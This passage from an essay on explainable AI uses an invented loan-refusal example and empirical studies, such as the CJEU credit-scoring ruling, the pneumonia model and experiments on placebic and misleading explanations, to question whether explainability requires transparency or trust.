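EBM may not be very readable either. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contour plots in such models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative uses at most 15 components in the main tests, each a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. It roughly matched EBM at predicting who survived the Titanic, but its error in predicting bicycle rentals was about a third higher (66 against 49). There is a trade-off between readability and accuracy even among models generally called readable.

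Whether to accept such a loss depends on the decision being made. Lipton warns that doctors' trust in transparent models could get in the way of better health care, and that a demand for transparency may simply reflect an institution's bias against new methods. For a loan, a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable if it yields a model that applicants and regulators can check. But this doesn't make transparency necessary for explainability. Rudin's principle is about which model to use, and a bank could be wrong to use the forest and still be able to explain why it refused Ines.

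### Visible workings that nobody can use

Transparency isn't enough for explainability either, unless the addressee can use what the bank reveals. The printout of the forest was one example, and the linear model with 3,000 inputs is another. Even if the bank published its formula, all its weights and the code that computes the inputs, Ines still wouldn't know what to change, though an analyst might find the same material very useful.

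The problem predates machine learning. Nunes and Jannach note that early expert systems often explained their advice by listing the chain of rules they had applied. Non-experts often found these lists hard to understand, so in many cases only developers used them, to find faults. Although the rules were visible and accurate, the explanations often didn't help the people who had to act on the advice.

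Lenders also have reasons not to publish everything. Lipton observes that applicants can improve some credit scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. Publishing the formula would make this easier and could make the model's predictions less reliable.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how much a company must reveal. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

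The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule. The company had given the data subject, CK, only limited explanations and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. CK tried to have the ruling enforced, and in February 2022 the Administrative Court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the rule required.

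In its earlier SCHUFA judgment, from 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Dun & Bradstreet therefore couldn't avoid the duty by pointing out that the phone operator had made the final choice.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the passage in full. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In its press release, *Automated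 credit assessment* (2025), it stressed that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The Court suggested something close to the bank's true letter and rejected something close to the printout. "Actually applied" amounts to requiring fidelity, and "intelligible" to requiring understanding. The Court used the word "transparent" for the form of the explanation, not for the model. The judgment can't refute the necessity claim, because it interprets a right to information and doesn't define explainability. But it shows that a court can demand a real explanation without demanding a readable model.

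A trade secret does not automatically defeat the right to an explanation. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Judges or officials may therefore see more of the workings than the customer does, which is sensible because they need to check the explanation and the customer needs to use it.

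French law comes closer to requiring transparency. Under a 2016 Act, when a public body uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, that person can ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights that applied to their case. A public lender could comply in a few lines if it used the three-input scorecard, but it would have no short list of weights to give if it used the forest.

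### Actual and perceived transparency

Nunes and Jannach distinguish perceived transparency from actual transparency, and either can occur without the other. Ines might find the false letter completely clear, although it misdescribes the forest. She might also find the scorecard intimidating because it looks like mathematics, although she could do the sum in half a minute.

Pictures can also create a false impression of transparency. One common method highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce very different highlights, yet a viewer may think they show how the network processes images in general.

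The claim that explainability requires transparency must refer to actual transparency. If perceived transparency were enough, the bank could make its forest more explainable just by improving the wording of its letters, and even the false letter would count towards explainability. The survey allows this mistake because the taxonomy behind its list refers to *perceived* transparency. A questionnaire that asks applicants whether the system seems transparent measures only their perception, so it can't show that the system is transparent.

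A better test is to give Ines the scorecard and another applicant's details, and ask her to work out the score. If she gets it right, the scorecard is simulatable for her, even if she says it looks confusing.

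## Understanding: how the model and the user affect explainability

Whether Ines can work out a score from the scorecard depends on her as well as the scorecard. This fits the view of Hoffman and colleagues that being an explanation "is an interaction". If they are right, the bank has to find out what people learn from reading a letter, not just inspect it, to tell whether it explains a refusal.

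In the proposed chain, a good explanation improves the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works), which leads to better performance and appropriate trust. For example, after reading the true letter, Ines expects the forest to accept her if she owes $8,000, so she pays off $4,000 before applying again.

Any step in the chain can fail, so Hoffman and colleagues measure each one separately. Independent judges check an explanation for qualities such as clarity, and users rate their satisfaction with it. Researchers then test the users' mental models and record how well they do their tasks. Judges who knew nothing about the forest might approve the false letter, and Ines might be satisfied with it. But a test of her mental model would reveal the problem, because she would wrongly predict that the forest accepts her with an income of $41,000.

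### Satisfaction and tested understanding

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. To check their satisfaction scale, they asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30. The difference was large, but only marginally significant with so few people. The bad explanations were also easy to spot because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details.

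Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations that were empty but well presented in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for people in invented scenarios to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice scenario, one group got a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group got an empty one, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group got none. Everyone then faced ten new scenarios without help.

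In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The improvement was statistically significant compared with empty explanations but not compared with none, although people given useful explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than those given none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the assistant. The useful explanations mostly taught people about pensions, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from an expert system than about understanding a black box, but it is still a strong reason not to accept satisfaction as proof of understanding.

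Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, connect this problem with the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They warn that more explanatory material may make people feel they understand a system better without improving their understanding. If the bank adds three pages of background to its letters and applicants say they feel better informed, it still needs to test whether they understand more.

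### How the model affects understanding

The number of inputs matters even when a model is fully visible. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight inputs, shown either with all its weights or as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons.

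In the test, participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing each prediction. People who saw the two-input model's weights guessed best. Those who saw the eight-input model's weights guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same results. Seeing the weights therefore helped people understand the smaller model but made the larger one harder to understand, even though it was a simple formula with only eight inputs.

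The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those using a black box, probably because of information overload. In a later experiment, the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments in a short text, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the two-input model's weights were thus better at predicting its output, but not at noticing when that output was wrong.

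Sokol and Flach point out that even a short linear model explains something only to a person who knows what the weights mean, whether the inputs are on a common scale and how correlations between them affect the weights. Decision trees can also be misread, though they look easier. Sokol and Flach mention evidence that people without technical training assume the first question in a tree is about the most important input, which need not be true. If the first question in the bank's tree were about savings, Ines might start saving when her debt was the real obstacle.

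Some formats also suit certain patterns better than others. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of explaining a neural network with six inputs, a list of weights and a decision tree made up of rules. Some of their 340 participants saw one of these, and others saw both. Across 27,600 trials, participants predicted the network's output or changed one input to alter it. The weights helped most for participants who judged the quality of wines, where each input had a roughly steady effect. The rules helped more for those who classified mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. For the bank, a weight would describe the effect of debt well if every extra $1,000 lowered the score by the same amount, but a rule would do better if debt mattered only when savings were low.

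Changing an output was harder than predicting one, because people had to reason backwards from the result they wanted. That matters for Ines, who wants to know how to get a different decision. She could do well on a test of predicting the forest's decisions and still not know what to change.

### How the user affects understanding

Doran and colleagues use a doctor to illustrate how the user affects explainability. The doctor tells a patient the main signs that the tests revealed, without explaining how the tests work. With other doctors, the same doctor can trace a technical path from the symptoms and test results to the diagnosis, which they can check. Doran and colleagues compare the doctor to a comprehensible system for the patient and an interpretable one for the other doctors. The diagnosis and the reasons behind it are the same in both conversations, but the listeners differ in what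 they already know and what they intend to do with the answer.

The bank's forest has at least four kinds of audience. For each, the table gives an invented question, an explanation that might answer it and a way to test whether it did.

| Person | Question | Useful explanation | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, the applicant | What could I change to get the loan? | The true letter | She picks out the one changed application that the forest would accept |
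| Loan officer | Whom will the forest refuse, and what do I tell them? | A few rules, with a warning about exceptions | The officer predicts the forest's decisions on 20 new applications |
| Auditor | Does the forest treat some group unfairly? | Its decisions on pairs of applications that differ in one respect | The auditor finds a bias that a colleague has planted in a copy of the forest |
| Developer | Why does it do badly on self-employed applicants? | The trees and the data used to train them | The developer finds a fault that a colleague has planted in one tree |

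These tests call for different kinds of understanding, which Sokol and Flach describe as functional and structural. Someone with functional understanding of a light knows that flipping the switch turns it on, while someone with structural understanding knows how the circuit works. Ines needs functional understanding to know what happens when she changes her debt, and the developer needs structural understanding.

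The time available also matters. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs*, people in calm settings can work through long explanations, but in hectic ones they should get only the essentials. Mueller and colleagues describe research on simulated medical diagnosis in which explanations affected users' satisfaction and trust only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. They criticise most proposed explanation systems for ignoring these factors and giving every user the same explanation.

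### How large should the tree be?

A larger surrogate tree usually has higher fidelity but takes more work to read. Each end point, or leaf, gives one rule, and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions in any rule, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) explains. A tree of depth *d* has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so each extra level can double the number of rules.

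Suppose the bank fits five trees to its forest and compares them on the same 1,000 applicants as before, 100 of whom the forest refuses. The depth-3 tree is the one that agreed with the forest on 92% of applicants. The last column shows how many rules each tree adds, compared with the row above, per extra refusal it gets right.

| Depth | Rules to read | Agreement on all 1,000 | Refusals matched, out of 100 | Extra rules per extra refusal |
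|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90.5% | 30 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 92% | 60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 95% | 78 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 97.5% | 90 | 19 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99.2% | 97 | 549 |

No row is best for everyone. If each rule takes ten seconds to read, a loan officer on a two-minute phone call has time for the 8 rules of the depth-3 tree but not for 32. This officer would be right to choose depth 3, provided they know it misses 40 of the 100 refusals. Officers working from memory might want even fewer rules, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people had more trouble recalling rules than reading them.

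An auditor with a free afternoon could read 256 rules in about 43 minutes. A tree of depth 12 would take over ten hours longer to read and match only seven more of the forest's refusals. The extra reading would normally be a waste of time unless the auditor suspects that those seven people belong to a group the forest treats unfairly. If the auditor had a computer search the rules instead, the largest tree would be the obvious choice.

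Ines needs only the one rule that applies to her, which has at most twelve conditions even in a tree of depth 12. When a tree is too deep for people to reason about, Sokol and Flach suggest letting an algorithm do it. The algorithm could find a neighbouring leaf with the opposite result and show her which condition separates the two. She would do best with the simplest rule that is still correct when the bank tests it on the forest. The developer shouldn't choose any of these trees, since even one whose predictions always matched the forest's wouldn't show which of the forest's 500 trees was faulty.

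The same trade-off occurs with real data. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) describes trees that divide people into subgroups and recommend changes for each one. On one dataset, reducing the tree's depth from 3 to 2 cut the maximum number of subgroups from eight to four, but the recommendations got worse, going from 0.52 to 0.57 on a measure where lower is better. Halving the length of the summary may be worth that loss in quality.

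The number of rules isn't a perfect measure of difficulty, though. *Literati* (2026) presents a way to build trees whose questions can be more elaborate than a single cut-off such as "Is the debt above $10,000?". On one dataset, such a tree matched an ordinary tree's training accuracy with 25 leaves instead of 35, and on another with 20 instead of 40. A tree like this has fewer rules, but each rule may take longer to understand, so the bank would have to test both kinds of tree on readers.

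### Does more fidelity bring more understanding?

The choice between trees rests on the assumption that people understand a model better when its explanation is more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 people with university degrees. Participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A short stretch of each curve contained an added peak or an added valley, which determined the class but was hard to spot among the random ups and downs. The explanation was a coloured highlight on the important stretch.

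One group saw the highlight in the right place, while for the others the researchers moved it to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Highlight in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
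| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Losing 30% of the overlap brought people close to guessing, and losing more made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so the threshold below which the explanation hardly helps seems to lie somewhere between 70% and 100%. But moving a highlight is only one way to make an explanation inaccurate, so the bank can't apply the same threshold to its trees. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the badly placed highlights misled people or just gave them no useful information.

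Perfect fidelity didn't guarantee understanding either. With fully correct highlights, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Of those 23, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some of those last 11 may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the highlights without learning what the AI was doing.

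People's ratings of their own understanding were again a poor guide to their performance. In the group with the least accurate highlights, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group barely did better than chance. In the group with perfect highlights, 59% agreed, and their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance. In the other groups, the correlation was mostly around zero. So satisfaction surveys may be least informative when an explanation is inaccurate, which is when the bank would most need a warning.

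### When explanations do harm

In the catalogue of 57 qualities that Chazette and colleagues compiled, many entries include harms as well as benefits:

- *Efficiency*: an explanation can help people decide faster, but reading it takes time.
- *Effectiveness*: people may make better decisions, or they may let a convincing explanation talk them into a wrong one.
- *Privacy*: an explanation can reveal that a system relies on something connected with sensitive data, so that the developers can remove it. It can also expose sensitive data itself.
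- *Security*: users who understand a system's protections can adapt their behaviour to them, but attackers can use the same information.
- *Safety*: explanations can help people build safer systems, but can also distract a user at a critical moment.

The entry for understandability covers explanations that reduce a user's understanding as well as those that improve it. A confusing page of reasons can leave Ines knowing less than before, even though a better one would have helped her.

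A plus sign in the catalogue means only that a quality increases, which isn't always good for the user. For example, explainability gets a plus for persuasiveness because people are more likely to accept a decision that comes with an explanation. That benefits the bank, but it harms Ines if the explanation is false. The catalogue also doesn't include the size of the effects. Chazette and colleagues collected them from the literature, with an example for each, and discussed them with seven requirements engineers. The catalogue is therefore useful as a list of things to check, but it can't replace testing a particular system.

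### Finding out what people need

If explanations can do harm, the bank shouldn't explain everything to everyone. But asking people what they want explained is unreliable, as *Identifying Explanation Needs* points out. People offered an explanation tend to accept it because they see no downside, which researchers call the "why-not mentality". Open questions avoid this problem but require people to imagine what explanations they might have wanted.

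In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) instead asked 84 people what had confused or frustrated them in the three programs they had used most recently. The answers contained 315 needs for explanation. Some were about a system's behaviour, including its algorithms, and others were about how to do something, such as quoting a message in a group chat. An explanation of how to quote a message has to be accurate about the program's buttons and menus, but it doesn't need fidelity to a model. Most of the programs were everyday ones such as messaging apps, so the mix of needs may be different for a system that decides on loans.

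*Identifying Explanation Needs* looks for signs that a program could use to detect when a user needs an explanation. From the reports of 66 people, the researchers compiled 17 kinds of user behaviour, 8 system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions that accompanied such a need. One wrong password may be a typing error, but several in a row suggest that the person needs help. The bank could likewise offer a fuller explanation to applicants who keep going back and forth between the refusal letter and the application form. These signs come from people's memories of their own behaviour, and they wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding that the user hasn't noticed. An applicant misled by the false letter might show no signs at all.

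### Writing requirements that can fail

Once developers know what people need, they have to turn that need into a requirement. Obaidi and colleagues say the requirement should specify who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and in how much detail, and how to verify the result. If the requirement leaves too much open, nobody can check whether the system meets it, but if it specifies too much, the system may be impossible to build.

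Researchers drew up a guideline of ten properties that explainability requirements should have, after 20 practitioners had rated a longer list. They then built a tool that uses a language model to draft requirements and check them against the guideline. Six requirements engineers took 23.5% less time with the tool than without it, and 18 software developers saw no significant difference in quality between the requirements written each way. Both studies were small, and they assessed the requirements, not whether users understand the explanations that developers build from them.

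The bank could require that, after five minutes with their letter, at least 80% of refused applicants in a test can pick out which of four changed applications the forest would accept. About 25% would succeed by guessing. This is better than requiring that refusal letters be "understandable", because no result would clearly count as failing that requirement. The printout would fail the five-minute test because nobody could get through it in that time. The false letter would fail too, because the forest would still refuse applicants who followed it.

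The second failure matters for the necessity claim. The requirement doesn't mention fidelity, but the bank checks the applicants' answers against the forest itself, so an explanation that misdescribes the forest on this point can help them pass only by luck. Passing doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is faithful, because people can predict a system correctly while being wrong about how it works, as the experiment with the highlights suggests. An auditor or a developer would therefore need a different test.

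### Does dependence on users refute the claim?

The 2023 survey's sentence states when an AI agent is not explainable, but not to whom. If explainability depends on the user, the sentence is incomplete, just as "the ladder is long enough" is incomplete without mentioning a wall. A ladder can be long enough for one wall and too short for another, but whether it is long enough for a given wall is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, whether Ines can predict what would change the forest's decision is a fact about her and the forest, even if another applicant could not predict it.

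The one-of-each reading can easily be completed as the claim that a system is explainable to a person only if they can get an account of it that they can follow and that is accurate enough for their purpose. The differences between Ines, the loan officer, the auditor and the developer don't contradict this. They need different degrees of accuracy and can follow different things, but each needs an account that is at least somewhat accurate and that they can follow.

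The all-properties reading is harder to defend. If we complete it in the same way, it would mean that every user needs to be able to see the model's workings, and Ines doesn't. Its defenders could say instead that some users need to, such as the developer looking for a faulty tree. But then an opaque model is unexplainable only to certain people with certain questions, while the original claim was about the whole system.

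Showing that a system is not explainable to someone is also harder than showing that it is. More than half of the people with fully correct highlights did poorly at predicting the AI's decisions, but another kind of explanation might have worked for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a short text, without changing the model, and this removed most of the difference in how well people caught the model's mistake. If Ines fails the bank's test, the bank has learned that this letter doesn't explain the refusal to her. To conclude that the forest is unexplainable to her, the bank would need a reason to think that no other explanation could do better.

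## Trust and trustworthiness: condition, goal or effect?

Ines could read the bank's true letter, pass the test on it and still distrust the forest, perhaps because she thinks no sensible lender would refuse her over $4,000 of debt. Emamirad and colleagues include trust in their definition of XAI but trustworthiness in their list of properties. Whether her distrust counts against the system's explainability depends on whether the necessity claim requires trust or trustworthiness.

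### What it means to trust a model

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) write in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a person trusts a model to do something if they believe it can do it and accept the risk that it won't. They call the expected behaviour a "contract", and a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A loan officer might trust the forest to predict who will repay, but not to treat men and women alike. The officer risks a default, and Ines risks a refusal she doesn't deserve.

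Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company may build a good model with an attractive screen. A user who trusts the model because of the screen would still trust it if it got worse, so this trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, changing the model's real quality, and measuring their trust again. Suppose the bank's loan officers rate their trust in the forest at 8 out of 10, and the bank then runs a trial with a forest that makes twice as many mistakes. If the officers still give it an 8 after a month, their trust has little to do with how good the forest is.

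Distrust can be warranted too. If a model can't keep a contract, its users should ideally realise this, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues consider helping them do so an aim of explanation.

An explanation can even make a model more trustworthy. Suppose a bank's loan model makes the right decision for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a loan officer can rely on the model for salaried applicants and ignore its advice on the others.

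The necessity claim changes with the term:

| Property required | What the claim becomes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A system is not explainable unless people trust it | Someone understands a system and distrusts it |
| Trustworthiness | A system is not explainable unless it deserves trust | An explanation shows people that a system is unsafe |
| Warranted trust | A system is not explainable unless people trust it because it deserves trust | Either of the above |

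The version about trust is hard to believe. It implies that the bank could make its forest more explainable by advertising it, and that a hostile newspaper article would make it less explainable. It also overlooks part of the purpose of explanations, which *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes can help people see when not to trust a prediction as well as when to trust one. The version about trustworthiness is more plausible, and it can be tested on a well-documented case.

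### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

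Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. This is the pattern Lipton describes, and it arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else in the networks needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression instead.

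Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M, the readable additive model from the 2023 survey's table, on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph that any doctor could read. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The earlier project had missed both patterns. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the project could miss the chest pain pattern because the old rule-based system happened to learn no rule about it, so nobody suspected that the neural network had learned the pattern.

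The GA2M is a counterexample to the claim that explainability requires trustworthiness. Its graphs are the model, so their fidelity is perfect, and doctors could understand them well enough to work out why the asthma graph sloped the wrong way. Yet a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients who needed intensive care. Caruana and colleagues could fix this by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph. That would make the model more trustworthy but hardly more explainable, since doctors could already read all 56 of its terms.

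A defender of the claim might answer that the model was trustworthy for at least one purpose. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care patients normally get, and patients with asthma did die less often. The model needed repair only for decisions about treatment. It therefore had some trustworthiness, which is all that the some-degree reading of the necessity claim requires.

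This defends the claim only by making it almost trivial. Nearly any working model is trustworthy with respect to some contract, such as one to return a score within two seconds. The contract also doesn't affect how well people can understand the model. A doctor deciding whom to admit could read the asthma graph as easily as an insurer could, although the model was safe only for the insurer to use.

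### Should the explanation be trustworthy instead?

A better reply is that "trustworthiness" should describe the explanation, not the system. The pneumonia model is then no counterexample, because the asthma graph was a completely reliable guide to an unreliable model. *Who to Trust, How and Why*, a 2023 literature review, found that papers on trust in AI rarely discussed this kind of trustworthiness, that is, whether the explanations themselves were accurate or reliable.

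Trustworthiness is a separate requirement from fidelity only if a trustworthy explanation has to be more than accurate. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) define a system as trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if (a) it works properly in that context and (b) the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it. Applied to an explanation, (a) becomes fidelity, and (b) adds the requirement that the reader have good reason to think the explanation is accurate.

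Suppose the bank's counterfactual program writes a true letter to half of the refused applicants and a false one to the rest, and nobody knows which are which. Ines gets a true one, so her letter has fidelity, but she would be unwise to spend $4,000 based on it. If the bank reran the forest to check every letter before posting it, and told her so, she could act on hers with confidence.

Part (b) clearly matters for what Ines should do, but it is less clear that the system's explainability depends on it. A program that is right only half the time does little to help applicants understand their refusals, but that is already a failure of fidelity, measured over all the letters instead of one. If the program's letters are nearly always true, applicants who believe them will have correct expectations about the forest, even if they have seen no proof. Philosophers might still deny that someone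 who believes a letter without good reason really understands anything. On that view, explainability requires both fidelity and evidence of it.

The reply therefore reduces trustworthiness to fidelity, perhaps with an added check. This undermines the one-of-each reading, because an accurate explanation would then meet most of the requirements in both halves of the claim. The printout of all 500 trees is fully trustworthy in this sense, but Ines can't use it. The survey also separates the two properties, since its table gives LORE, XExplore and the unnamed recommender ticks for fidelity but not for trustworthiness. Anyone who makes this reply is revising the claim more than interpreting it.

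### Empty explanations

If trust is an effect of explanation, researchers can measure it. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) builds on an older psychology experiment in which someone asked people at a library copier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

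Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a diet app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations. A second saw "placebic" ones, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third read how the algorithm used these details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw the certainty of each recommendation.

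| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were too small for statistical tests, and Eiband and colleagues ran none. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never happened. All ten people who saw these explanations trusted the algorithm, but its quality can't have caused their trust because it didn't exist.

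Empty explanations don't always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI. In an image classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people who saw explanations with little human meaning underestimated the system's accuracy and so trusted it less than its accuracy warranted.

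### Explanations of wrong advice

Many experiments have found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually much better than the people. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. People would have reached 87% by always agreeing with the AI. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree more often would therefore look helpful in such a test.

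Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made no significant difference (88%). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

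The averages obscure two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

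The law school result is little evidence about fidelity, since a researcher wrote those explanations, including a supporting argument for each wrong answer. They were good arguments for the AI's answers but had nothing to do with how it chose them. The beer result is more worrying because those highlights came from LIME, a real explanation method.

In a later experiment, people had a better chance to catch the errors. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of a system's scores, of which three were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each qualification had counted for or against the applicant. When a score was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and anyone who compared it with the CV could tell. For example, one chart counted English skills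 against an applicant who spoke fluent English.

The charts didn't have the intended effect. They made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the scores than people who didn't, even though this explanation contained evidence of the error. People with charts also felt they understood the system better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale). Participants overall still trusted the wrong scores less than the accurate ones, so they weren't following the system blindly.

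### A biased model that people trusted

*How do I fool you?*, by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), concerns a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail. The model used race and gender, which law students had overwhelmingly said such a model should ignore. Lakkaraju and Bastani then showed 41 of these students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

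| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation that mentioned neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation that mentioned neither, but included factors the students considered relevant | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too large to ignore. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a follow-up, six other students could explore the model's behaviour, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

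The two misleading explanations reproduce nearly all of the model's outputs but give the wrong impression of how it reaches them, as did the surrogate that used Ines's savings in place of her debt.

The results also refute the claim that an AI system must be trusted to be explainable. By that standard, the model was least explainable to the students who read its actual rules, and most explainable to those who saw the explanation that misled them most. Yet the students who read the rules and rejected the model understood it best, and their distrust was warranted.

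### The average effect on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. It means that the two measures share about 4% of their variation. The results also varied widely between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular explanation will do.

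The studies measured how much people trusted a system, mostly with questionnaires, but not whether that trust was warranted. This makes even a precise average hard to interpret. For example, people might initially trust ten systems, five good and five bad, at 5 out of 10. If perfect explanations then raised their trust in the good systems to 8 and lowered it in the bad ones to 2, the average would still be 5 and the correlation between explanation and trust would be zero, even though every explanation did what it should.

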